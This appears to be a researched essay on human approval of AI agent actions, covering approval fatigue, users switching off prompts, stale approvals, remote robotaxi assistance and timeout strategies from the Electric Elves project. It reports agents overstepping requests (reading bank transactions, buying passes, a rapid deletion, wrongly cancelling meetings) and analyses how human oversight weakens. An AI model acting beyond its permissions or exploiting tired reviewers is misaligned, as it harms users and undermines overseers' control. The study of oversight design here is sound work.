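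Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was recognisable from the information available. Testers who met the command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 per cent of the time.

That decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random, or how many testers were in the early and late groups. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it even if it had come earlier.

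Even at face value, fatigue within the session explains little of the failure. If every tester had been as alert as the early ones, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and missed about 870. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything when fresh, whereas even the early testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Giving reviewers more breaks could therefore, at best, bring the 5 per cent figure back to 17 per cent.

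The low starting point may partly reflect the setting. The reviewers were working with code that wasn't theirs, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it published the result in an announcement that made its automated check the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

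Reviewers did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). It analysed results from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

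One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven oversteps. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the legitimate actions and sent the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the person. This group blocked 53.9 per cent. Removing eight harmless prompts brought no visible improvement, even though people spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt, compared with about eight in the first group. The remaining prompts were also harder, which may explain the extra time. A third group set standing rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts each and blocked only about 40 per cent of the oversteps.

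This counts against the idea that cutting prompts improves judgement whatever their volume. It is not strong evidence against approval fatigue, because eighteen prompts take only a couple of minutes and, under Turan's formula with C = 25, a reviewer would not yet have started to tire.

Yan's results also show that an approval the experimenter counts as wrong is not necessarily careless. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people allowed the agent to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven allowed it to announce publicly that the user was travelling. People who had stopped reading would have approved both at similar rates. Those who approved the call probably thought it was useful.

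A reviewer can also fail because the prompt leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers made 12 approval decisions each, with 20 people using each of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces presented the same facts, one as a chronological log and the other organised around the combined effect of the agent's actions. Because the number of requests was constant, the design can separate poor presentation from missing information, but 12 decisions per person are too few to show how a long day affects a reviewer.

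Neither Anthropic nor Yan followed the same reviewer through hundreds of requests with several planted errors spread among them. Such an experiment would replace Turan's assumed slope of 0.02 with a measured one, and Turan names a human study of this kind as the obvious next step.

### When reviewers turn the prompts off

Outside experiments, a tired reviewer can also turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were auto-approved, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking. Without auto-approval, according to the paper, users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

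In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and a fresh reviewer would learn no more from the prompt than a tired one. Some reports involved both problems. The reports can't show how often auto-approval ends well, but they suggest that some reviewers switch to it before their attention has had time to decline.

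Anthropic's figures suggest that bypassing approval prompts is common. Among Claude Code users, 62 per cent have at some time skipped permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. A study that counts only answered prompts leaves out these sessions.

People also seem to forgo manual approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share exceeds 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions or more, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 per cent at around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced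 users. The Decoder takes this to mean that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The rise is only about four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the rate.

Experienced users approve actions less often and interrupt more, so they seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. If they had merely stopped caring, they would probably interrupt less.

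There are other explanations, though. The default settings require approval of every action (study text reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026), so part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. Anyone who reached 750 sessions between September and the study's publication in February averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start. Users also have more to interrupt when an agent runs for longer without asking for approval. The rates don't show whether the interruptions stopped mistakes or just redirected the work.

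### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Fatigue within a day is one part of a larger argument by Mitchell and colleagues, who hold that the way companies now build and use agents damages the human oversight it depends on. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has to judge an agent's actions as it runs, because testing can't foresee every failure.
2. Judging them well takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and why, and skill in the underlying task.
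3. Agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than a person can read them, and keep asking for approval, which exhausts attention.
4. Long use of automation also weakens understanding and skill, because the person has fewer occasions to practise either.
5. Developers commonly train and evaluate AI systems using human feedback, so careless approvals can reward agents for output that is easy to approve.

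The third premise fits the Anthropic experiment, with the reservations above. The fourth extends Bainbridge's point about operators of automated plants to people who review agents, and the evidence for it is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of feeling detached from code they have to review, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. Neither shows that people who review agents for a year become worse at it. A company could test this by giving its reviewers the same kind of planted errors every few months, when they are rested.

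The risk in the fifth premise depends on developers treating an approval as proof that the action was right. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such training can be part of oversight if developers check approvals against independent measures of review quality. But the first three premises, if true, are enough to show that adding an approval prompt does not by itself give a company reliable oversight, even if reviewers keep all their skill.

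Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that people judge the documents a search engine returns but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that following a plan of many steps as it unfolds is much harder than judging a document. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

The data on experienced users suggest a stronger version of the objection. Perhaps people adapt by no longer approving each step and intervening only when something looks wrong. On this view, a fall in manual approvals is a sign that the reviewer has learned which steps need attention, and the user who approves 97 per cent of prompts was gaining little from reviewing most of them.

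This works only if a person who is mostly watching notices when to step in. Mitchell and colleagues point to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who shift from acting to monitoring lose track of the situation but still have to be alert enough to step in when it matters. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's study of unmanned aircraft had the same problem. The doubled interruption rate shows that experienced users still intervene, but measuring how much they miss would require planting errors.

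Selective intervention also requires that the reviewer have time to step in or a way to undo what the agent has done. A developer watching an agent edit code can usually restore the previous version, so a late interruption wastes only a few minutes of work. Even an attentive watcher would have had little chance of stopping the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so such an action still needs approval before it runs, from a reviewer alert enough to read the request.

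## Stale approvals: when the situation changes before the answer arrives

Even an attentive reviewer can approve an action that is no longer right by the time it happens. For instance, the approval to delete the supposed duplicates goes stale if a customer books under one of them before the reviewer answers.

An approval becomes stale when the situation it was based on changes, regardless of its age. Approval to archive a closed account is still good a week later if the account is still closed, but approval to buy shares at a certain price may be useless after two seconds.

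### How approvals go stale

An approval can go stale because the evidence changes. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval. A person's approval would go stale in the same way.

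The action can also become unnecessary before the approval arrives. If a colleague merges the duplicate customer records by hand at 10:15, the deletion has no purpose at 10:28. Approving an unnecessary action often only wastes the reviewer's time, but it does harm if the action still has an effect, such as giving a customer a second refund.

The same action can also come to have a different effect. Suppose the approved command is "delete every row marked as a duplicate", and another program marks 300 more rows at 10:20. The same command now deletes 4,300 rows instead of 4,000. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, produced a similar failure in a coding agent that runs several sessions at once. One session asked to write to a file. While that request waited, a second session got approval for its own change and saved a newer version. Nobody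 had withdrawn the first session's approval, so the system carried out the older write and the newer version was lost. The system had checked that the user, file, operation and permission were in order, but not that the file was still the version the approval concerned.

Refusals can go stale too. If a reviewer rejects an invoice because it has no purchase order, and the order arrives a minute later, the reason for the refusal no longer applies. A stale refusal is easier to miss than a stale approval because nothing happens to draw attention to it.

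### Stale or wrong from the start

An approval that was wrong when the reviewer gave it is a different problem from a stale one. Bhadane and colleagues illustrate both with an application to insure commercial property worth $8.2 million, which needs a senior underwriter's approval. The agent summarises three separate exceptions to the guidelines as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the application based on that summary. The junior underwriter lacks the authority to approve it, and acting on the approval sooner would not fix that. A senior underwriter then reviews the three exceptions and gives a valid approval. That approval becomes stale when an inspector reports a fourth exception before the insurer commits to the policy.

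A bad outcome alone doesn't show whether the action was already unacceptable when the reviewer approved it or became so before the system carried it out. To find out, someone has to judge the action at both times. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) did this in five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They applied a fixed rule to each action when the system proposed it and again eight simulation steps later. Of the actions that were acceptable at first, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent had become unacceptable by the second check, depending on the system.

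Shraga and colleagues also had four language models approve actions in the sensor network. Between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later, but these include actions that the models should never have approved. A company that counts only the approvals that ended badly also combines stale approvals with ones that were wrong from the start, and may pay to speed up reviews when it needs to improve their quality.

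### How long an approval lasts

Suppose the relevant facts change at random, c times an hour on average, and that any change invalidates the approval. The probability that the approval is still valid after t hours is then:

probability still valid = e^(−c × t)

If the facts change once an hour on average, an approval has a 92 per cent chance of still being valid after five minutes, 72 per cent after 20 minutes and 14 per cent after two hours.

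Waits usually vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of w hours, the formula becomes:

probability still valid = 1 / (1 + c × w)

For waits that average 20 minutes, this gives a 75 per cent chance that an approval is still valid when it arrives. The busy reviewer with 27 two-minute requests an hour has waits of this kind, so a quarter of that reviewer's approvals would be stale on arrival. At 15 requests an hour, the mean wait is four minutes and about 6 per cent would be stale.

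The risk of a stale approval starts to grow when the agent reads the facts, which may be well before it sends the request. If the reviewer sees only what the agent saw at 10:00, the deletion approval has a 37 per cent chance of being stale by 10:28. If the screen loads the current rows when the reviewer opens the request at 10:25, only the three minutes of review count and the chance drops to 5 per cent, provided the reviewer notices what has changed. This is probably the easiest improvement to make, since nobody has to work faster.

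The model is wrong when changes follow a schedule. If prices change at midnight, an approval from 23:50 is safe for ten minutes and then stale, whatever the average rate of change. The model is also wrong when the agent causes the change itself. If an agent requests ten refunds from the same budget, the first six may use it up and make the other four approvals stale. Facts may also change fastest when waits are longest. A power cut changes conditions on the road and fills the queue of requests at the same time, so an estimate from average rates would be too optimistic.

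Conditions can also change back. Shraga and colleagues counted every action whose verdict differed between the two checks, in either direction. In two of the five systems, the share of such actions was already near 48 per cent after one step and barely changed after that. In a third, a simulated online marketplace, it rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. A model in which changes are permanent, fitted to the 16.5 per cent figure, would predict about 76 per cent after eight steps. The random-change model is therefore better for a rough estimate of risk than for deciding whether a particular approval is still valid.

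### Age of information

An agent may send the reviewer a series of updates rather than the single snapshot considered so far. For example, a warehouse agent may report stock levels to a buyer, who approves orders based on the latest report. Age of information is the time since the sender produced the newest update that the recipient has received. If the newest report the buyer has read describes the warehouse at 9:40, the age of information at 10:00 is 20 minutes. It grows until the buyer reads a newer report.

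Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-time status*, asked how often a source should send updates. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, a survey of the research that followed, give the answer for a single queue with the same assumptions as the latency formula earlier. With u for utilisation:

mean age = (1 / service rate) × (1 + 1/u + u² / (1 − u))

The term 1/u is large when updates are rare, and the last term grows without limit as the queue approaches full load. The age is lowest at a utilisation of about 0.53, when the recipient is idle for almost half the time. If the buyer needs two minutes on average to read a report, the formula gives:

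| Reports per hour | Utilisation | Mean time from sending to reading | Mean age of the buyer's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 2.2 min | 22 min |
| 16 | 0.53 | 4.3 min | 7 min |
| 27 | 0.90 | 20 min | 20 min |

At three reports an hour, each one gets through quickly, but the next comes an average of 20 minutes later. At 27 an hour, a newer report is always waiting behind older ones. If an agent goes from 16 reports an hour to 27 to keep the buyer better informed, the buyer's information becomes almost three times as old.

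The remedy is to discard a waiting report when a newer one arrives. If only the newest waiting report stays in the queue, the mean age at 27 reports an hour is about five minutes, according to another formula in the survey, and sending more reports no longer increases it. An agent with new data should likewise update its waiting request instead of adding a second one. It should be careful about replacing a request that the reviewer is already reading. Yates and colleagues show that if every update takes the same time to process and each new one interrupts the last, very frequent updates make the information older again, because few are finished.

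*Age of Information Upon Decisions* (2018) proves that in a single-queue model with decisions at random moments, deciding more often does not change the average age of the information behind each decision. In this model, a buyer who approves orders twice as often would still work from reports that are, on average, just as old.

A warehouse report from 22 minutes ago is still accurate if nothing there has changed since, so a designer needs to know how quickly the facts change as well as how old the report is.

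### Safeguards between the request and the action

To protect against stale approvals, the agent's request should first identify the exact action and the version of the data behind it. For the deletion, the request should list the 4,000 rows with a version number for each, because a description such as "all marked duplicates" may cover different rows later. Zhang and colleagues' design records the user, the session, the operation, the file and its revision number, as well as a digest, a short code computed from the command's details that changes if they do. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also limits an approval to one use, so that a retry or a second copy of the agent can't reuse it. In its example, somebody approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, which invalidates the approval even though the invoice hasn't changed.

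When an answer comes in, the system has to match it to the request that is still pending. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a programming recipe, gives each request an identifier and accepts an answer only if it carries the identifier of the pending request. Otherwise a late yes to one deletion could release a different one that the agent had proposed in the meantime. A matching identifier doesn't establish that the data are unchanged, though, and the recipe describes no check of the data between the yes and the action. (Its sample action only writes a log message, but a developer who copies the pattern for a real deletion would have to add one.)

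An expiry limits how long the system may use an approval, whereas a timeout limits how long it waits for an answer. A fixed expiry can be impractical. If the facts change once an hour and a company wants approvals to be valid 95 per cent of the time, the model allows only about three minutes after the agent reads the data, which is less than most reviewers would need.

Shraga and colleagues calculate a separate expiry for each approval. They divide the distance between the current value and the limit by how fast the value has recently been moving. Suppose an action is acceptable while a network loses at most 10 per cent of its data packets. If the loss is now 4 per cent and has been moving by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. With this rule, the share of approvals that had gone stale after eight steps fell from 3.4–24.7 per cent to 0–1.8 per cent. In the sensor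 network, the system performed as well with this rule as with no expiry, but noticeably worse with a fixed age limit. Shraga and colleagues compared performance only in that system, and the rule works only for values that move gradually towards a limit, not for sudden changes such as a customer's new booking.

The most direct safeguard is to recheck the conditions just before acting. The system compares the versions recorded in the approval with the current ones and checks that the action is still needed. If a row has changed, the system holds the deletion and asks again, ideally showing the reviewer what is different. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, a stale approval remains void even if the facts change back. If the $7,200 estimate turns out to be a typing error and is changed back to $4,800, the claim still needs a new decision. This rule is cautious, but it means the system doesn't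 have to work out whether anything important happened in between.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, writing both the cases and the rules themselves. The design detected all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, stopped 14 of the actions in time, and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system, which they acknowledge was deliberately unable to recheck approvals, let all 15 through. A simple check of the amount at payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The results show that the mechanism works as specified, but not how often real approvals go stale.

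Zhang and colleagues' test had a similar limit. Their version check blocked all 160 conflicting writes in a controlled experiment, as a correct comparison of version numbers should.

### The gap that remains

Rechecking shortens the period in which facts can change unnoticed, but doesn't remove it. If the system checks the rows and starts the deletion a second later, a booking can arrive within that second. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the facts change once an hour, the chance of a change during a one-second gap is about one in 3,600, compared with more than one in three during the original 28 minutes.

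A database can often eliminate the gap between the check and the write by performing both as a single indivisible ("atomic") step. The agent sends an instruction such as "delete this row only if it is still version 17", and the database prevents anything else from changing the row between the check and the deletion. Zhang and colleagues require atomic checks and writes for files. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), which notes that an approval can be "authentic yet stale", recommends that the same step also use up the approval.

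A system can't keep the facts from changing between the recheck and the effect when the effect happens somewhere else. A payment may leave the company while the approval is valid and reach the bank after the facts have changed, which is how the one harmful action got through in Bhadane and colleagues' test. Their guarantee also covers only changes that have reached the system's records. If the inspector has found a fourth exception but hasn't filed the report, a recheck will miss it. Nor can a car's software stop road conditions from changing while it checks whether to proceed. In such cases the company needs a way to reverse the action, or has to accept some risk.

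### When the system keeps asking

A system that asks again after every change may never get to act. If each answer takes exactly two hours and the facts change once an hour on average, only 14 per cent of answers arrive before the facts change. On average, the system would need more than seven requests and about 15 hours to get one usable approval.

Repeating requests also delays the other requests in the queue. At 27 requests an hour, a quarter of the approvals arrive stale. Sending those requests again adds almost seven an hour, which takes the total above the 30 that the reviewer can handle. The queue then grows, and the longer waits make a larger share of the approvals stale. In Bhadane and colleagues' scripted cases, rechecking raised the share of proposed actions that went to a person from 11.6 to 32.6 per cent. Those extra requests were mostly justified, but they still take up reviewers'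 time.

Some repeat decisions are avoidable because not every change matters. Bhadane and colleagues built five stress cases in which 10 to 20 irrelevant events followed each approval. A version that treated any change in the file as relevant made 74 new decisions, while one that checked only the facts behind the approval made none. The narrower version is safe only if its list of facts is complete. If the list for a deletion check omits new bookings, the system will treat the approval as still valid after a customer books, and delete the booking.

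A reviewer can also approve a condition instead of a snapshot. "Pay this claim if it stays below $5,000" still applies if the amount changes from $4,800 to $4,850, whereas approval of the exact amount doesn't. One of the harmless cases in the test needed a second decision only because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same limit. For the deletion, the reviewer might approve removing any listed row that has had no new booking and have the system skip the rest. If this still doesn't produce a usable answer after two or three attempts, the system should either stop asking and take its default action, or block changes to the data for the few minutes that a review takes.

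### Delays in remote driving assistance

Robotaxi companies face the same problem on a much shorter timescale. On 3 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how long their cars wait for remote assistants. He published the findings on 31 March and urged federal safety officials to investigate, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives these one-way transmission delays in milliseconds, where a dash means that it has no figure:

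| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote *driving* dangerous, but says that no study or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote *assistance*. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation that would include standards for the delay.

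Old pictures can lead to bad advice, as the report says, but the delay it concentrates on is probably the smaller part of the wait. Another vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds, and almost 70 metres in the five seconds an assistant might take to look and answer. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February says the average total time, including the assistant's review, is "a matter of seconds", but gives no worst case.

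Waymo also states in the letter that the car's software resolves a "vast majority" of its requests before an assistant has answered. The assistant's answer is then no longer needed, but it does no harm as long as the car ignores it. Waymo says that its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed. But Waymo gives no numbers, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often assistants intervene. An average over all requests also hides the minority in which the car is stuck and a late answer matters.

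The companies rely on rechecking answers that arrive late. Zoox wrote to the senator that even if an assistant's information is out of date, its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Motional wrote that its car evaluates its surroundings when it carries out the guidance, and May Mobility blocks expired commands. Waymo describes a case in which an assistant suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Aurora says that if no answer comes, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

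This kind of check should work well for hazards the car can detect without help, such as a cyclist. It is less reassuring when the car has asked for help because it doesn't understand the scene. If the car can't tell whether a road is closed, it can't easily tell whether advice about the closure is out of date. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

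## How long to wait, and what to do when nobody answers

When nobody answers, the system has to either keep waiting or act without an answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried both around 2000 with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants they built for their own group. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong and how the researchers fixed it.

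The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. If a user was late for a meeting and didn't answer, colleagues waited in the meeting room without any news.

The researchers then gave Friday a five-minute timeout, after which it decided by itself. This worked better, but the agents still made some bad mistakes when used around the clock. After one timeout, Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third agent delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

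No single timeout could suit all of Friday's requests. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether they wanted to present. If these times follow an exponential distribution, as Scerri and colleagues assume, 63 per cent of workstation answers would arrive before a five-minute timeout, but only 8 per cent of handheld answers would. With that timeout, Friday would make about nine in ten of these decisions itself when its user was out of the office, including the kinds it made badly.

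### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan for getting no answer. They call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Each step either gives somebody control of the decision or changes the team's arrangements to allow more time for it.

In their notation, H(5)A means the human has control for up to five minutes and then the agent decides. H alone means the agent asks and waits forever, and A alone means it acts at once. D is a step that buys time, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. An agent following H(5)DH(10)A would ask, delay the meeting after five minutes of silence, wait up to ten minutes more and then decide.

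To compare strategies, the model uses four kinds of information:

- the expected quality of a decision by the human, Q_H(t), or by the agent, Q_A(t), at time t, which combines the chance of a mistake with its cost
- the probability of a response over time, p(t)
- the wait cost, W(t), which grows until some deadline and then stays level
- the price of buying time, and how much time it buys

Acting at once is worth the quality of the agent's decision minus any wait cost so far:

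value of A = Q_A(0) − W(0)

If the human answers at time t, the answer is worth Q_H(t) − W(t). Nobody knows in advance when it will come, so the model weights each possible time by its probability and adds up the results:

value of H = ∫₀^∞ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt

With a timeout at T, the sum stops there, and the agent's own decision covers the remaining cases:

value of H(T)A = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

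S(T) is the probability that the human hasn't answered by time T. The agent should choose the strategy with the highest value. Scerri and colleagues assume in these formulas that the agent can decide instantly once it takes back control.

### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating the value gives the best time to take control back. If both decision qualities are constant, the derivative of H(T)A with respect to T is:

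S(T) × [r × (Q_H − Q_A) − W′(T)]

Here r is the response rate, the chance per minute that an answer arrives if none has come yet, and W′ is the rate at which the wait cost grows. The derivative is zero when:

response rate × human's quality advantage = growth rate of the wait cost

The left side is the expected gain from waiting another minute, and the right side is the loss from that delay. The system should keep waiting as long as the gain is larger.

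Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer on average, so the response rate is 0.1 per minute. The reviewer's decision is worth $60 more than the agent's, and waiting t minutes costs 0.25t² dollars. Waiting another minute then gains an expected $6. The wait cost grows by 0.5t dollars a minute, which reaches $6 after 12 minutes, so the timeout should be 12 minutes. The table sets the value of acting at once to zero.

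| Timeout | Chance of an answer in time | Expected wait cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (act at once) | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 5 min | 39% | $4.50 | $19.10 |
| 10 min | 63% | $13.20 | $24.70 |
| 12 min | 70% | $16.90 | $25.10 |
| 15 min | 78% | $22.10 | $24.50 |
| 30 min | 95% | $40.00 | $17.00 |
| Wait for ever | 100% | $50.00 | $10.00 |

Any timeout between 10 and 15 minutes comes within a dollar of the best one, so a designer can choose a good timeout from rough estimates. Waiting indefinitely guarantees the better decision, but the delay removes most of that decision's value.

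This rule gives a slower reviewer less time. If the mean response time is 20 minutes instead of ten, another minute of waiting has an expected gain of only $3, and the best timeout falls to six minutes.

### Steady costs and silent reviewers

If the wait cost rises by a steady $5 a minute, the agent should wait, because the expected gain is still $6. After an hour of silence both figures are unchanged, so it should still wait. If the cost is $7 a minute, it shouldn't ask at all. With a linear wait cost and a constant response rate, the best choice is therefore either never to ask or never to stop waiting. (If the cost is exactly $6, every timeout is equally good.) Scerri and colleagues likewise conclude that the agent should never take control back if the user already has it, the response rate is constant and costs don't accelerate.

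If reviewers respond at a constant rate, one who has been silent for an hour is as likely to answer in the next minute as one who has only just received the request. This sounds wrong, because someone who has waited an hour for a reply to a short message starts to suspect that nobody is there, and a constant rate rules that suspicion out.

In a more realistic model, the agent should eventually stop waiting. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the reviewer is at their desk and answers in five minutes on average, and a 20 per cent chance that they have left for the day. The quality advantage is still $60 and waiting costs $3 a minute. The response rate starts at 0.16 per minute, so another minute of waiting is worth $9.60. Each minute without an answer makes it more likely that the reviewer has left, which lowers the rate. After about 12 minutes, the chance that they have left has risen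 to 75 per cent and another minute is worth only the $3 it costs, so the agent should stop.

The rule can also stop the agent too early. If the reviewer is in a meeting from 10:00 to 10:25, the response rate at 10:00 is zero, and the rule would end the wait immediately. But waiting may still be right if the delay does little harm and the reviewer nearly always answers right after meetings. When the response rate rises later, a designer has to compare the values of complete strategies, as Scerri and colleagues' full model does.

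### Buying time

Buying time moves the system back to an earlier point on the wait-cost curve, where costs grow more slowly. If the agent buys v minutes at time s for a price k, an answer from the human at a later time t is worth:

Q_H(t) − W(s) + W(s − v) − W(t − v) − k

The team still bears the wait cost up to s, but after that the cost grows at the rate it had v minutes earlier. In the example with the 12-minute timeout, suppose the agent has had no answer by minute 12 and delays the meeting by ten minutes. Without the delay, the wait cost at minute 15 would be $56.25. With it, the wait cost is $36 for the first 12 minutes and $5.25 for the next three, so the total is $41.25 plus the cost of the delay itself.

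At minute 12, having ten more minutes is worth about $18 more to the agent than deciding then, so it should reschedule if doing so costs less than $18.

In Scerri and colleagues' examples, delaying to give the user more time to respond helps most when the chance of a response is neither very low nor very high. The extra time is probably wasted if the user is unlikely to answer, and it adds little if the user is about to answer anyway. They also prove that no fixed number of delays is best in every situation. For meetings, they penalized each further delay more heavily, because it annoys the other participants more, and prohibited a fourth. These rules would have stopped the agent that delayed a meeting almost 50 times, and they give an agent a reason to choose one long delay over many short ones.

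### How the assistants performed

In the revised version, Friday chose its actions with a Markov decision process, a method that looks ahead over possible events and finds the best action for each situation. For each meeting it distinguished 2,800 situations, based on details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier delays. Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of some simple strategies with their model:

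| Situation | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −200 quadrillion | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The figures for waiting without limit (H) are extreme because Scerri and colleagues assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so the figures mainly show that this strategy is the worst. The more informative last row shows that when the user is away and many people are waiting, asking first is no better than deciding at once, and delaying the meeting makes things worse.

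Ten people used the revised system heavily from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of the delays themselves. The agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were typically minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some users started coming to meetings a minute or two early so that their agents wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

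That is encouraging, but the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Scerri and colleagues also acknowledge that subjective feedback makes it hard to tell whether the decisions were optimal.

Sometimes a plain timeout was enough. Friday also ran auctions to choose presenters for research meetings, and the auctions' costs and bidding patterns varied little from week to week. Three lines of code that followed HA would have closed three past auctions within hours of when the full method did. But when Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases.

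They also varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. Friday asked most often when the penalty was in the middle of the range, and acted most autonomously when it was very low or very high. If the penalty is low, a mistaken delay does little harm, so Friday can decide by itself. If it is very high, the meeting clearly shouldn't move. In between, the right choice is less clear, so the user's judgement is worth waiting for.

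The same pattern appeared when Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting, but the reason was different when the penalty was high. Friday then decided by itself because it couldn't risk a slow answer, even though its own decision might be poor. An agent that rarely asks may therefore be competent or just short of time.

### Using the wait

Scerri and colleagues considered one decision at a time, and acknowledged that a user who gets many at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. It can ask the person, search old records, or do work that doesn't depend on the information. If it finds the information in the records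 before the person answers, it withdraws the question.

An agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking that scores each agent separately will always put the right question first, because the best order depends on all the questions waiting.

They therefore propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than with three common rules for when to ask. They assume that the system has the true chances of success and that people always answer correctly, so these figures are probably optimistic for a real office.

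An agent can't get a missing approval by searching old records, but it can work on something else while it waits. The delay then does less harm, which justifies a longer timeout. The agent can also save the reviewer time by withdrawing a request that is no longer needed, such as one to delete duplicates that a colleague has already merged.

### Choosing a default action

The system still needs a default action for when the timeout passes. It could refuse, proceed, pass the request to another reviewer, buy time, or take a smaller step that it can reverse. How well each option works depends on what the agent proposed:

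| Default action | Pay an $80 refund | Block a card after suspected fraud | Drive across a junction with dark signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The customer waits or asks again | A thief can keep spending | The car stays in the lane and may block others |
| Proceed | The company may pay an invalid claim | An honest customer may be unable to pay | The car may cause a crash |
| Pass to another reviewer | Works if someone answers within a day or so | Works if someone answers within minutes | Works only if another assistant is free |
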